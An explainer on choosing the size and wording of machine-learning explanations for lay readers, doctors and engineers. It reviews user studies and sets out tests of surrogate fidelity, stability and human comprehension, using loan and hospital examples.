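In *Explainability Fact Sheets*, Sokol and Flach (2020) propose a standard form for developers to describe explanation methods. Its entry on the intended audience separates knowledge of the subject from knowledge of machine learning. A cardiologist, for example, knows a great deal about hearts but may never have seen a regression weight. Elsewhere, they mention experience with the format, since some people are uncomfortable with graphs or tables regardless of their other knowledge.

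A reader who knows the subject can tell whether a condition in a rule or tree makes sense. One who knows machine learning will remember that a surrogate model can disagree with the network, and that the weights of correlated inputs are unreliable. Practice with the format helps a reader find the right branch of a tree or bar in a chart without mistakes.

Many people have trouble reading charts. In *COGAM*, Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues gave online participants a tutorial on line and bar charts, then a test with a pass mark of 80%. Only 398 of the 1,858 people who attempted the survey passed, although all were experienced online workers with high approval ratings. A shorter chart might not have helped the rest much, and a sentence might have been better.

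### Why an expert might manage a longer explanation

The psychologist George Miller argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in mind at once. An item can be a cognitive chunk, which groups several pieces of information into one unit. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* illustrates this with the letters CIAFBINSA, which are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA.

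Suppose a hospital's network predicts which patients will need intensive care, and one rule explaining its predictions is "IF blood sugar is high AND there are ketones in the blood AND the blood is acidic AND age is over 65, THEN high risk". A lay reader has to remember four conditions. A doctor recognises the first three as diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes, and so has to remember only that and the patient's age.

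The doctor's advantage depends on whether the rule's conditions form a pattern that doctors learn. High blood sugar, a recent change of address and admission at a weekend do not, so a doctor would have as many items to remember as anyone else. An algorithm that picks conditions only for fidelity may well produce rules like this. Expertise should therefore help most when the explanation groups conditions the way experts already do.

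### New terms, extra lines and repetition

Lage and colleagues measured how explanation size affects people who have no such groupings by inventing a subject that no participant could already know. Participants read rules about which foods or medicines suited particular aliens. A rule might be that vegetables or grains suited an alien when it was calm, or when it was nodding and the weather was sunny.

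The researchers recruited 900 people online, 150 for each of six experiments, and kept the 52 to 70 in each who did well enough on practice questions. Participants chose a suitable recommendation, checked one that the system had made, or judged whether a change to one fact would affect whether a recommendation was right. The experiments varied three things:

- The length of the rules: 2, 5 or 10 lines, with 2 or 5 terms in the output of each line.
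- The number of new concepts: 1, 3 or 5 combinations of conditions, either defined under a name of their own or written out wherever they applied.
- Repetition: each input condition appeared 2, 3, 4 or 5 times.

The table shows the estimated extra time for a correct answer.

| Change to the rules | Medicines | Recipes |
|---|---|---|
| One more new concept | 6.0 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| One more term in each output | 2.4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
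| One more line | 1.2 seconds | 1.0 seconds |
| One more repetition of each condition | 1.9 seconds (not significant) | 0.9 seconds (not significant) |

Increasing the number of new concepts from one to five added about 24 seconds, while increasing the length from two lines to ten added eight or nine. The result for new concepts was clear for both recipes and medicines. The result for length is a little less certain, because the paper's text reports it as significant only for recipes, but the paper's figures are much stronger for medicines. The two labels may have been swapped.

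None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed, and expect people with a time limit to make more mistakes instead. A loan officer with a queue of applicants might face such a limit.

In the experiments, people answered 8 to 13 seconds faster when all the conditions were written out in the rule than when some were replaced by a newly named concept. For example, the lender could define a "settled applicant" as someone with at least a year in the job and at most two missed payments, and then write "IF settled applicant AND income above 30,000, THEN approve" instead of listing all three conditions. One possible reason this is slower is that readers have to look at both the definition and the rule.

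This is consistent with the idea that chunks help experts. A name saves effort when the reader already knows what it stands for, as a doctor knows ketoacidosis, but learning a new one on the spot takes extra work. Lage and colleagues mention an earlier study in which recognisable concepts sometimes made people faster. They did not vary familiarity themselves, so it is a likely but untested explanation.

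### How far into a tree the reader has to go

A tree's total size matters less to a reader who needs only a small part of it. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) asked 69 people 98 questions, and 52 of them answered every question. The trees had 3 to 11 leaves and sorted animals into classes such as mammals and insects, so everyone knew the subject.

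The researchers varied the number of leaves, the number of branches at each test, and what they call question depth, which is the depth of the deepest leaf someone has to consult to answer a question. Question depth mattered most. When people classified an animal, greater question depth made them significantly slower in 13 of 18 comparisons, and they rated the question as harder in 16 of 18. More leaves also slowed people down, but not when the answer was near the top of the tree.

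The lender can use this result without removing any leaves. Suppose one tree decides 70% of applications after two tests and the other 30% after five, while another tree decides 30% after two and 70% after five. Applicants go through an average of 2.9 tests in the first tree and 4.1 in the second. If the trees have similar fidelity, the lender should choose the one with the shorter average path.

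The number of leaves is a better guide than depth to how comprehensible a whole decision tree is. When people rated the comprehensibility of 11 whole trees, their ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves and 0.57 with depth. This supports limiting leaves for an auditor, who has to take in the whole tree, and path length for an applicant, though the trees were all fairly small.

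Wording also made a large difference. Negative statements were harder to check than positive ones, and this affected difficulty more than adding depth, leaves or branches did. In direct comparisons on a scale from −3 to 3, people preferred a tree with 4 leaves to one with 10 by an average of 1.92, and a tree with meaningful names to one with meaningless names by 1.54. Readers may therefore value clear names almost as much as having six fewer leaves.

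Piltaver and colleagues also compared 19 data mining researchers with 26 students who had taken at least an introductory course in the subject. The table shows how often each group was right on three harder tasks.

| Task | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Say which facts would have to change, or stay the same, for a different answer | 96% | 83% |
| Check a general statement against the tree | About equal | About equal |
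| Find an unusual property, such as a bird that can't fly | 89% | 64% |

The experts were also better at classifying an animal. The students made mistakes about three times as often, though the best students did as well as some of the experts. Everyone knew about animals, so the gap must come from knowledge of machine learning, practice with decision trees, or other differences between researchers and students. A hospital therefore can't use these figures to predict how well its doctors would do with a decision tree about patients.

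### Replacing several weights with one curve

An explanation can sometimes be made shorter without losing detail. Suppose the risk of an unpaid loan falls with the applicant's age until 40 and rises afterwards. A curve can express this relationship, unlike a single weight for age, and may make several other weights unnecessary. A generalised additive model has one such curve for each input and adds up their values.

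Abdul and colleagues built a method that keeps curves for the inputs that need them, uses ordinary weights for some others and drops the rest. They measure a curve's size by the number of sections between its turning points, so the curve for age counts as two. They timed 305 people memorising charts to find out how much effort each part takes. A straight line drawn as a separate graph slowed people more than the same line shown as a bar. However, their formula explained only about a third of the variation in reading times, even with the readers' age and recall included.

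The 398 people who passed the test on charts took part in the main experiment, which used models of Boston house prices with up to 12 inputs. Each participant saw a sparse linear model, a model made only of curves, or a mixture of the two. They memorised it, redrew parts of it from memory, and then worked out, with the chart back in view, how much the price would change if one input changed.

| | Sparse linear model | Mixture | All curves |
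|---|---|---|---|
| Time to read and memorise | Shorter | Shorter | Longest |
| Recall of the relationships | Better | Better | Worst |
| Answers about a change, with the chart in view | Worst | In between | Best |

The fullest explanation was the most useful when people could look at it, although it was also the hardest to remember. They could read the effect of a change directly from a curve, whereas with weights they had to multiply, and some participants found negative weights confusing. Even lay readers can therefore benefit from a larger explanation, as long as they can read charts and keep it in front of them.

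Abdul and colleagues chose a favourable example of the mixture, one about as accurate as the curves and about as easy to read as the linear model. In simulations, two of four data sets offered such a mixture. With data on the strength of concrete, making the chart easier to read made the model less accurate. These results concern accuracy, so a lender using curves as a surrogate would have to measure fidelity separately.

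The three groups rated the mental effort similarly, although their reading times and recall differed. An explanation may therefore be too long even if readers don't say so when asked.

### When a longer explanation is more convincing

Experts sometimes reject an explanation for being too short. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) describes a 1993 study in which Igor Kononenko showed doctors rules from a decision tree. The doctors thought the rules were too short and preferred a method that weighted every attribute and sorted the attributes into those for and against the diagnosis.

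In a 2014 position paper on comprehensible models, Alex Freitas also criticises using size as the only measure of comprehensibility. Piltaver and colleagues, who build on that paper, warn that pursuing small models can produce ones too simple to be either accurate or comprehensible.

The doctors' complaint makes sense if they wanted a description of the disease. Fürnkranz and colleagues give the example of an elephant. "It has a trunk" is enough to tell an elephant from every other animal, but it leaves out the size, the tusks, the big ears and the grey skin. Algorithms that build short rules select distinguishing features like the trunk. A doctor who knows that a disease usually comes with six symptoms may distrust a rule that mentions only one, even if that symptom identifies every case.

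Fürnkranz and colleagues then tested whether lay people also prefer longer rules. They showed online participants pairs of rules that made the same prediction and covered a similar number of cases. In one pair, both rules predicted that a mushroom was edible. The short rule's only condition was that the mushroom smells of anise. The long rule's conditions were broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and a brown spore print. Participants made 1,002 judgements about which rule in a pair was more plausible.

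The table shows the correlation between a rule's length and people's preference for it. A positive number means they preferred longer rules. For the last column, participants first had to pass test questions on the meaning of "and".

| Subject | Pairs of rules | Correlation | Correlation after the test on "and" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 10 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Quality of life in cities | 36 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
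| Traffic accidents | 80 | 0.05 | – |
| Films | 32 | −0.01 | – |

People preferred longer rules about mushrooms and cities, and showed no clear preference between longer and shorter rules on the other two subjects. For cities, the preference disappeared among people who had shown that they understood "and". In everyday speech, "friends and colleagues" usually means everyone in either group, so a reader may think that an extra condition widens a rule when it narrows it. Misreading "and" can't fully explain the mushroom result, because most of that preference remained among people who understood the word, although ten pairs of rules are not many.

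In another test, the researchers printed the precision and coverage of each rule about films. People then tended to prefer the more precise rule but ignored coverage. A lender that prints "this rule applies to 2% of applicants" can't assume readers will give the number much weight.

### Accepting an explanation and understanding it

Fürnkranz and colleagues call one model more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes applying it, and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it. Their experiment measured only plausibility. The doctors' complaints in 1993 are also evidence only about plausibility, since they show what doctors would accept but not whether doctors could predict anything better with the longer explanation.

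An explanation that people accept too readily can do harm. Lage and colleagues cite a 2015 study of systems that advise doctors, in which very detailed explanations increased trust but also led to over-reliance on the advice. Short explanations, or none, prevented the over-reliance but reduced trust. A lender could exploit the effect of detail on trust by padding its refusals with true but irrelevant facts, and applicants might complain less without understanding the decision any better.

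An explanation can mislead even people who know the subject well. Sokol and Flach point out that people are more likely to accept reasons that fit what they already believe, and tend to ignore information that doesn't. A doctor may be satisfied with a long list of familiar symptoms even if the network relied on something else, such as which hospital took the scan.

Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a more honest way to meet the doctors' complaint. Their method leaves the short rule as it is and adds "supporting factors", which are other facts that differ markedly between patients with and without the disease. Medical experts found rules more plausible with these additions. If the rule explains a network, the supporting factors should have their own heading, such as "also common in these patients, but not part of the rule". Otherwise the doctor may conclude that the network used them.

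### Does expertise call for a larger explanation?

It is easy to assume that experts need larger explanations because they do better with them. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021), in *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, offer a formula that helps to separate the two ideas. In simplified form, the best explanation for a reader is the one with the highest value of

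(probability that this reader draws the right conclusion from it) × (prior weight)

where the prior weight expresses a general preference, for example for shallow trees over deep ones. Suppose a small tree has a prior weight of 0.55 and a large one 0.45, and three readers have the following chances of drawing the right conclusion.

| Reader | Small tree | Large tree | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
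| Lay person | 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.33 | 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.18 | Small |
| Expert A | 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.33 | 0.90 × 0.45 = 0.41 | Large |
| Expert B | 0.90 × 0.55 = 0.50 | 0.80 × 0.45 = 0.36 | Small |

Both experts do much better than the lay person with the large tree, but only expert A should receive it, because expert B does even better with the small tree. An experiment justifies giving experts larger explanations only if it shows that the extra size helps them, or at least harms them less than it harms other people.

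There is little evidence that experts can handle larger explanations than novices can. Piltaver and colleagues report the scores of experts and students by task, not by tree size. The gap between the two groups was widest when they had to find an unusual property, which requires looking over most of the tree, so experts may cope better with more material. But that was also the hardest task, and a hard question about a small tree might have produced the same gap.

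The most direct support for matching size to expertise comes from a study by Allahyari and Lavesson (2011), which Fürnkranz and colleagues summarise. Students compared pairs of trees or rule sets. They found the larger models more comprehensible when the subject was employment contracts, which the researchers expected them to know about, and the smaller ones more comprehensible when it was contact lenses. However, the students gave opinions and did not have to use the models, and the two data sets may differ in ways other than familiarity.

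Other results suggest that expertise or the explanation's size matters less than expected. In a small study, knowing about image networks made no significant difference to how well people used pictures of what a channel responds to. Bin Rawshan and colleagues found no significant effect of size, though they tested only a narrow range.

A job title is therefore a poor basis for choosing the size of an explanation, though it is a better basis for choosing the words, because a doctor knows medical terms that a patient does not. Without better evidence, the safest policy is to start everyone with a fairly small explanation in terms they know and make it easy to ask for more. Sokol and Flach similarly recommend letting people adjust the complexity or, if that isn't possible, keeping the explanation as simple as possible unless they ask for a more complex one.

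### Choosing a starting size

The numbers in this table are judgements, meant only as starting points. No experiment has established them as the best sizes.

| Form | Show first | Show on request |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse linear model | 3 inputs and a line for "everything else" | Up to 8 inputs, sorted into those for and against |
| Decision tree | The reader's own path, with at most 3 tests | The whole tree, with up to 10 leaves |
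| Decision rules | Up to 3 rules with at most 2 conditions each, and the default | Up to 10 rules |
| Feature visualisation | 2 synthetic pictures, 9 photographs that activate the unit strongly and 9 that activate it weakly | More groups of photographs, including moderately activating ones |

The upper limits for trees and rules are close to the largest sizes that Piltaver et al. and Lage et al. tested. People may be able to use larger trees and rules, but those experiments provide no evidence that they can.

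The lender can then adjust the explanation in five steps:

1. Measure fidelity at the starting size and at the larger size. If the difference is negligible, the larger version has little to offer except reassurance.
2. If readers struggle, first replace any unfamiliar or newly defined terms, and turn negative statements into positive ones.
3. If they still struggle, reduce the number of tests or conditions that one answer requires.
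4. Only then remove whole rules, leaves or weights. Don't spend much effort on removing repetition, which had little effect on readers.
5. Measure fidelity again after every cut. If a cut lowers it noticeably, restore the detail or make it available on request.

This order starts with the changes that don't reduce fidelity. It also follows the measured increases in time, although those come from tests using rules about aliens and may differ for weights or trees.

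The size of an explanation should depend on the decision as well as the reader. One condition is enough to explain the refusal of an applicant who has missed nine payments and would be refused whatever else changed. But when an applicant is close to the decision boundary and six facts each made a small difference, giving a single reason would be misleading, and the explanation should show even a lay reader that the decision was close.

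### Adding detail without changing the story

A short explanation and a long one can contradict each other if the lender fits them separately. In the short one, the lasso may give debt a larger weight because income is left out and debt is correlated with it. A reader who asks for more detail would then see the weight of debt shrink for no apparent reason.

To avoid this, the lender can fit only the larger model and hide part of it. Suppose a model with eight inputs gives an applicant a score of −5, so the lender refuses the application.

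| Shown first | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Missed payments | −9 |
| Years in present job | +6 |
| Debt | −4 |
| Everything else | +2 |
| Total | −5 |

If the applicant asks about "everything else", the lender can split it into +3 for income, −2 for a short credit history, and +1 for the remaining three inputs and the constant together. The first three lines and the total stay the same.

A tree needs more care to shorten, because if the lender cuts off the lower branches, each group of applicants gets the most common decision in that group, which may be wrong for the person reading it. The first screen should therefore show the applicant's full path, with redundant conditions merged. If the path is still too long, the lender has reason to look for a different tree or a different form of explanation.

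### A lay applicant

The applicant knows a lot about their own finances but probably nothing about machine learning, and may not be used to reading charts. They most likely want to know what to change. After checking the change on the network, the lender could start by telling them: "The main reason for the refusal was your three missed payments. If you had missed only two, and everything else had been the same, the system would have approved the loan."

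The lender can add the table of contributions on request, under a heading such as "How the other facts counted". It should replace terms like "credit utilisation" with "how much of your credit limit you are using". If the applicant still can't follow the explanation, the lender should check the wording and the chart before removing any facts, since a shorter list with the same unfamiliar terms may be no easier to understand.

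### A clinician

A doctor deciding whether to trust a neural network's warning about one patient knows medicine very well but may have little practice with surrogate models. A reasonable start is one rule with two or three conditions in ordinary clinical terms, such as "ketoacidosis AND age over 65", shown with its precision and coverage. A named concept like ketoacidosis should save time because the doctor already knows what it means.

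But the name must match what the network responds to. If the fitted rule's acidity limit differs from the one in the medical definition, "ketoacidosis" will mislead the doctor about patients between the two limits. The hospital can put the standard definition into the rule, measure the rule's fidelity to the network, and print the exact limits instead if fidelity drops.

Below the rule, the hospital could list up to five supporting factors under their own heading, which should satisfy a doctor who finds the rule too short. It should also list any strong influence that makes no medical sense, such as the type of scanner. A doctor may be the only person who can recognise it as a fault, and listing only plausible symptoms would hide it.

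### A network engineer

An engineer who studies a hidden unit is used to decision trees and weights but may know little about the field the network is used in. An engineer working on a hospital's neural network, for example, would have no trouble with a tree of depth 4 but may need "ketoacidosis" spelled out as its three conditions. The same rule may therefore need different wording for the engineer and for a doctor.

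For a unit in an image network, the engineer could start with the pictures and photographs in the table and a rule with at most three concepts. Larger formulas can follow, each with its fidelity, so that the engineer can see whether the tenth concept adds anything. Labels such as "feature 212" are new terms to everyone except the person who has been studying that feature, so someone reading a formula with five of them would have to learn five new concepts at once. The engineer's colleagues will probably read the formula faster if it describes what each feature responds to instead of giving its number.

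## Testing the explanation before it is used

The lender should test every explanation before an applicant sees it, because an explanation of the right size can still be wrong about the network, and even a correct one can mislead its reader. Automated checks come first, so that people are asked to learn only the explanations that pass.

| Check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| 1. Compare the surrogate with the network on new inputs, including rare groups and close decisions | Fidelity is much lower for one group than overall |
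| 2. Refit the surrogate on resampled data | The main reason for the same decision changes |
| 3. If the explanation describes an internal part, change that part | The output doesn't move as predicted, or moves just as much where it shouldn't |
| 4. Test people like the intended explainees | They do no better than people without the explanation |

### Fidelity on new inputs

Suppose the lender runs the surrogate and the network on 100 random new applications and finds no disagreement. If the true rate of disagreement were 3%, the chance of 100 agreements in a row would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. The lender can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3%. With 300 agreements and no disagreement, the limit falls to about 1%.

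A single fidelity figure also doesn't show where the surrogate and the network disagree. If the network refuses 5% of applicants, a surrogate that approves everyone has a fidelity of 95% and is wrong about every refusal. A surrogate can also have a fidelity of 95% and be wrong about everyone in some other group that makes up 5% of applicants.

Random samples contain few members of rare groups. If 2% of applicants have a past bankruptcy, a random sample of 100 contains two of them on average, and about 13% of samples that size contain none. A sample of 100 applications from people with a past bankruptcy gives a better measure of fidelity for that group.

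Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, compared fidelity between groups defined by sex or race, using data on incomes, bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. Fidelity for the worst-served group was up to 21% below the average. Giving such groups more weight when fitting the surrogate narrowed the gaps in some cases but did not close them.

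These gaps matter to anyone who uses a surrogate to judge whether a network is fair. Suppose the network approves 70% of older applicants and 50% of younger ones, while the surrogate approves 68% and 62%. The network's approval rates differ by 20 percentage points, but the surrogate's differ by only 6, which understates the disparity by 14 points. Balagopalan and colleagues proved that this distortion always equals the difference between the surrogate's average errors for the two groups. Here those errors are −2 points for older applicants and +12 for younger ones.

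Close decisions also need a separate fidelity measurement. Suppose the network gives 10% of applicants a probability of approval between 40% and 60%. If the surrogate agrees with the network on half of these applicants and on all of the others, its overall fidelity is again 95%. But it is no better than a coin toss on the close decisions, where a small change in an application could change the outcome.

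Comparing probabilities as well as decisions shows how far the surrogate's outputs are from the network's. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) measures disagreement as the average squared difference between the two probabilities, over a stated distribution of inputs that can differ from the one used for fitting. If the network outputs 0.51 and the surrogate 0.49, the decisions differ but the squared difference is only 0.0004. If they output 0.95 and 0.55, the decisions agree but the squared difference is 0.16, because the surrogate gives a narrow approval where the network gives a clear one.

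### Reasons that change after refitting

To test stability, the lender can draw 1,000 applications at random from the 1,000 it used for fitting, putting each one back before the next draw. The resulting sample includes some applications more than once and omits about 370. The lender refits the surrogate to this sample, repeats the process until it has 20 surrogates, and compares the reasons it gets from them for the same applicants.

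Surrogates with equal fidelity can give different reasons, as with income and credit limit. Suppose two surrogates both list missed payments and time in the job, but one also lists debt and the other income. They share two of the four inputs listed, an overlap of 50%. The main reason matters most to an applicant. If the main reason is missed payments in 12 refits and debt in 8, the lender shouldn't tell the applicant that missed payments were decisive.

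With trees, comparing the reasons on each applicant's path is better than comparing the shape of the whole tree, because two trees can test the same conditions in a different order and still give most applicants the same reasons.

A local explanation should also work for people very similar to the applicant. *ExplainReduce* (2025) measures instability by applying each local surrogate to the nearest neighbours of the case it explains and averaging its errors. If an explanation works for one applicant but fails for five others with nearly the same income, debt and history, it is probably a chance result of how the surrogate was fitted.

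Stability is necessary but proves little by itself. The surrogate that approves everyone is perfectly stable.

### Changing an internal part

An engineer testing a description of a hidden unit should write down a prediction before changing anything. Suppose the description is "snow", and the engineer thinks the unit makes the classifier mistake huskies for wolves. The engineer would then predict that switching the unit off will correct many of these mistakes in snowy photographs and change few answers in photographs without snow.

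If switching off the unit changes the answer from "wolf" to "husky" for 40 of 100 snowy huskies, but changes only 3 of 100 answers for photographs taken on grass, the description has passed a demanding test. If it also changes 38 of the answers on grass, the unit does something broader than detect snow. The engineer should also switch off a few other units with similar activations, to rule out that any disturbance of that size would have the same effect.

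Setting a unit to zero can put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. Setting it to its average activation on photographs without snow is less disruptive. If the change has only a small effect, the network can do without the unit, but the description of the unit may still be correct. The network may have another way to reach the same answer, as OthelloGPT did for most moves.

### A prediction test

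*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) describes a good way to test whether explanations help people predict a network's outputs. In its forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the network's outputs, predicted its outputs for new cases, studied the same 16 examples again with explanations, and then predicted the outputs for the new cases a second time. The test cases were never explained, because an explanation often gives away the output. The network was wrong on half of the test cases, so participants couldn't do well just by working out the true answer.

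One weakness is that everyone saw the test cases twice, so practice could have raised the second score. A separate group without explanations avoids this. For the lender, the forward test could work as follows:

1. Recruit people like the intended explainees, and assign them at random to a group with the explanation and a group without it.
2. Show both groups the same 16 past applications with the network's decisions.
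3. Ask everyone to predict the network's decision on 20 new applications. Include ten approvals and ten refusals, and some decisions that a sensible person wouldn't expect.
4. Make sure that the surrogate and the network disagree on four of the 20.
5. Hide the explanation for half of the cases, chosen at random for each participant.

The four disagreements show what happens to people who trust the explanation when it is wrong. Suppose the groups score as follows.

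| | Explanation in view | No-explanation group |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate and network agree | 85% | 70% |
| Surrogate and network disagree | 20% | 60% |

The test contains far more disagreements than occur in practice. If the surrogate's fidelity is 93%, the lender should weight the two rows by 0.93 and 0.07, which gives overall scores of 80% and 69%. The explanation helps overall, but it makes people much worse at predicting the decisions it gets wrong. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) likewise treats a fall in accuracy after people see an explanation as a sign that it misled them.

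The cases without the explanation show whether people have learned anything they can use later. If their score on these cases drops to the other group's level, they were only reading answers off the explanation. That is acceptable only if officers will have the explanation on screen and won't need to remember it.

### A test of finding changes

In the counterfactual test, each participant gets ten refused applications and changes one fact in each to try to get it approved. The lender runs each changed application through both the surrogate and the network. If the change works on neither, the participant probably misread the explanation. If it works only on the surrogate, the participant read the explanation correctly, but the surrogate's threshold is in the wrong place.

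This test also needs a group that sees no explanation, because people could guess from common sense that paying off debts helps. The lender should limit the size of the changes, since almost any network would approve an applicant with no debt and a huge income.

Hase and Bansal gave people changes to the input and asked them to predict the new output. This test is easier to run with many participants, but an applicant has to find the change, so the lender should test whether people can find it.

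### How much of a score is luck

Someone who guesses between "approve" and "refuse" 20 times has about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right, because 21,700 of the 1,048,576 possible sequences of right and wrong answers have at least 15 right. The chance of getting 14 or more right is nearly 6%. If ten people all guess, there is a 19% chance that at least one of them gets 15 or more right.

Doing better than chance is also too easy a standard. In Hase and Bansal's experiment, people who had not yet seen explanations were already right about 71% of the time on tabular data. A person with a 70% chance of being right on each case scores 15 or more out of 20 in about 42% of tests. The lender therefore has to compare the two groups' averages. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, the lender needs about 30 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a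 true difference of 10 points.

Many explanations may fail such a comparison. Hase and Bansal tested five kinds on film reviews and the Adult data, with 32 students. Only LIME on the Adult data clearly raised accuracy across both tests, by 11 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 9 points either way. Even this result is less certain than it looks, because ten comparisons give a roughly 13% chance of at least one looking this strong by luck. Rules from the *Anchors* method raised accuracy on the same data by 5 points, which was not significant.

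### Why satisfaction ratings are not enough

In the driving experiment, people did not do best with the form of explanation they preferred. Ratings of how well an explanation works also seem to be a poor guide to how much it helps. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. On tabular data, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in participants' accuracy of between −2.6 and +5.3 percentage points, so the ratings may not have predicted accuracy at all. A combination of four explanations received some of the highest ratings but did not clearly help.

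Ratings can even favour the worse explanation. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Buçinca, Lin and colleagues asked people to judge whether a plate of food was high in fat, with advice from a simulated AI system. One explanation listed the ingredients the system had recognised, and the other showed four similar plates. Most people preferred and trusted the list. But when the advice was wrong, participants were right 48% of the time with the list and 63% with the similar plates.

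A prediction test would not have shown this difference. When Buçinca and colleagues asked another group to predict the system's answers, people were right 64% of the time with either explanation. They also preferred the similar plates, whereas people making real decisions preferred the other explanation. Buçinca and colleagues think that a prediction task forces people to study the explanation, while someone making a decision can ignore it. A loan officer who will have to overrule the network should therefore practise making whole decisions, including some where the network is wrong. This is especially important because people who could see a model's weights were worse at catching its mistakes.

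A reader's approval doesn't establish that an explanation is correct. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) points out that someone who sees a strange explanation can't tell whether the network or the explanation is at fault. A sensible-looking explanation may also be an inaccurate description of a bad network.

### Conclusions that the explanation does not support

People may also understand everything in an explanation and then draw conclusions that go beyond it. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2025) tested this with 200 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The explanations described a decision tree or a logistic regression that predicted disease risk. They were exactly faithful to the model, so any misunderstanding came from the reader.

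For each explanation, participants marked two statements "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. One explanation was a bar chart of each input's importance, which doesn't show whether an input raises or lowers the predicted risk. The correct answer to "increasing one's BMI and insulin would increase the predicted risk" was therefore "cannot infer".

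| Explanation | Right about what it stated |
|---|---|
| Picture of how two inputs change the prediction | 85% |
| Bar chart of importance | 68% |
| A change that would alter the prediction | 53% |
| The whole model | 50% |

"Cannot infer" was the correct answer to four of the eight questions, but people chose it less than twice on average. People did best on those four questions with the suggested change, but only 39% were right. The two explanations that people found easiest were also the ones they over-interpreted most. With the bar chart and the whole model, people who wrongly drew a conclusion were more confident than those who correctly chose "Cannot infer".

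The lender can add questions like these to its own test. After reading "IF missed payments are more than two, THEN refuse", participants could judge the statement "With two missed payments, this applicant would get the loan". The rule covers only applicants with more than two missed payments, so the statement could be true or false. If many participants answer "true", the lender should add a sentence about what the rule leaves open, or show a change to the application whose effect it has checked on the network.

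In *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) propose pairing explanations so that each supplies information readers tend to assume from the other. For example, a suggested change to an input could come with a list of each input's contribution, so that readers don't assume the changed input is the most important one. Nobody has yet tested these pairs with people, and the disappointing result for Hase and Bansal's combination is a reason to test them before relying on them.

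### The illusion of explanatory depth

People tend to think they understand how a bicycle or a crossbow works until they have to explain it. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) looked for it in a setting close to the lender's. Its 107 online participants saw a model's predictions of whether borrowers would default, and rated their understanding from 1 to 7 several times.

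| Stage | Average rating |
|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | 4.33 |
| After seeing each input's contribution | 4.75 |
| After explaining the model in writing | 4.61 |
| After taking a test | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.64 |

Participants got 2.7 of the eight test questions right on average, compared with 1.9 for guessing. Their ratings of their own understanding didn't fall when they took the test, but did fall when they saw their results, as most people's confidence would after a poor mark. The more useful finding for the lender is that people rated their understanding fairly highly when they could answer only a third of the questions. Nobody was tested without explanations, so the experiment can't show how much the explanations helped.

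Technical training doesn't remove the problem. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists a model, charts that explained it, and questions meant to reveal six common problems. For one problem, the researchers had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made the predicted income jump at that age. Only four people noticed anything suspicious. One participant wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, the participants found 2.5 of the six problems and rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

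In a survey of 197 data scientists, at most 5.6% could accurately describe what the score on any of the charts meant, although everyone had a tutorial. Some saw charts with the input names rearranged, so that the least important inputs appeared the most important. They had less confidence in the model than the others did, but they were no more likely to voice suspicions and rated it about as ready for use. Respondents with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to use the model.

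The charts explained collections of trees and a model made of curves, not neural networks, but people can misread a score from any type of model. The lender could also show a third group an explanation with the names rearranged. If that group is just as satisfied as the one with the real explanation, satisfaction doesn't show whether people have examined the explanation.

Novices may need this kind of test most. The survey *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) cites an experiment in which novices gained less from explanations than experts did and were more likely to feel satisfied without good reason.

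### What to change after a failure

The right repair depends on which check failed. These suggestions are judgements based on how each form works.

| Failure | What to change first |
|---|---|
| Fidelity is low but rises as the explanation grows | Size: allow more weights, leaves or rules, and show some only on request |
| Fidelity stays low at every readable size | Form: try a tree if inputs interact (a low linearity score is a warning of this), or weights if influence is gradual |
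| Fidelity is low for one group | Scope: fit a separate explanation for that group |
| The main reason changes between refits | Input vocabulary: merge inputs that rise and fall together, then use more samples |
| Changing a unit doesn't have the predicted effect | The description: narrow or broaden it, or look for other units that do the same job |
| People misread the explanation while looking at it | Input vocabulary and wording, then size, then form |
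| People do well only with the explanation in view | Form: use fewer items to remember, or keep the explanation on the screen |
| People read it correctly but are wrong about the network | The surrogate: improve its fidelity on those cases, or stop using it for them |

After repairing the explanation, the lender should repeat all the checks with new applications and new participants. If the lender keeps adjusting the explanation until it passes on the same 20 cases, the final score will show only that the explanation suits those cases.

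If no readable surrogate passes, the lender should stop using one. It can still answer an applicant's questions by running the network on changed applications. This answers each question correctly but doesn't explain the network in general. If regulators or applicants need a general explanation, the lender can replace the network with a small tree or weighted sum, provided it is accurate enough. That model needs no surrogate, but the lender still has to test whether people understand it.
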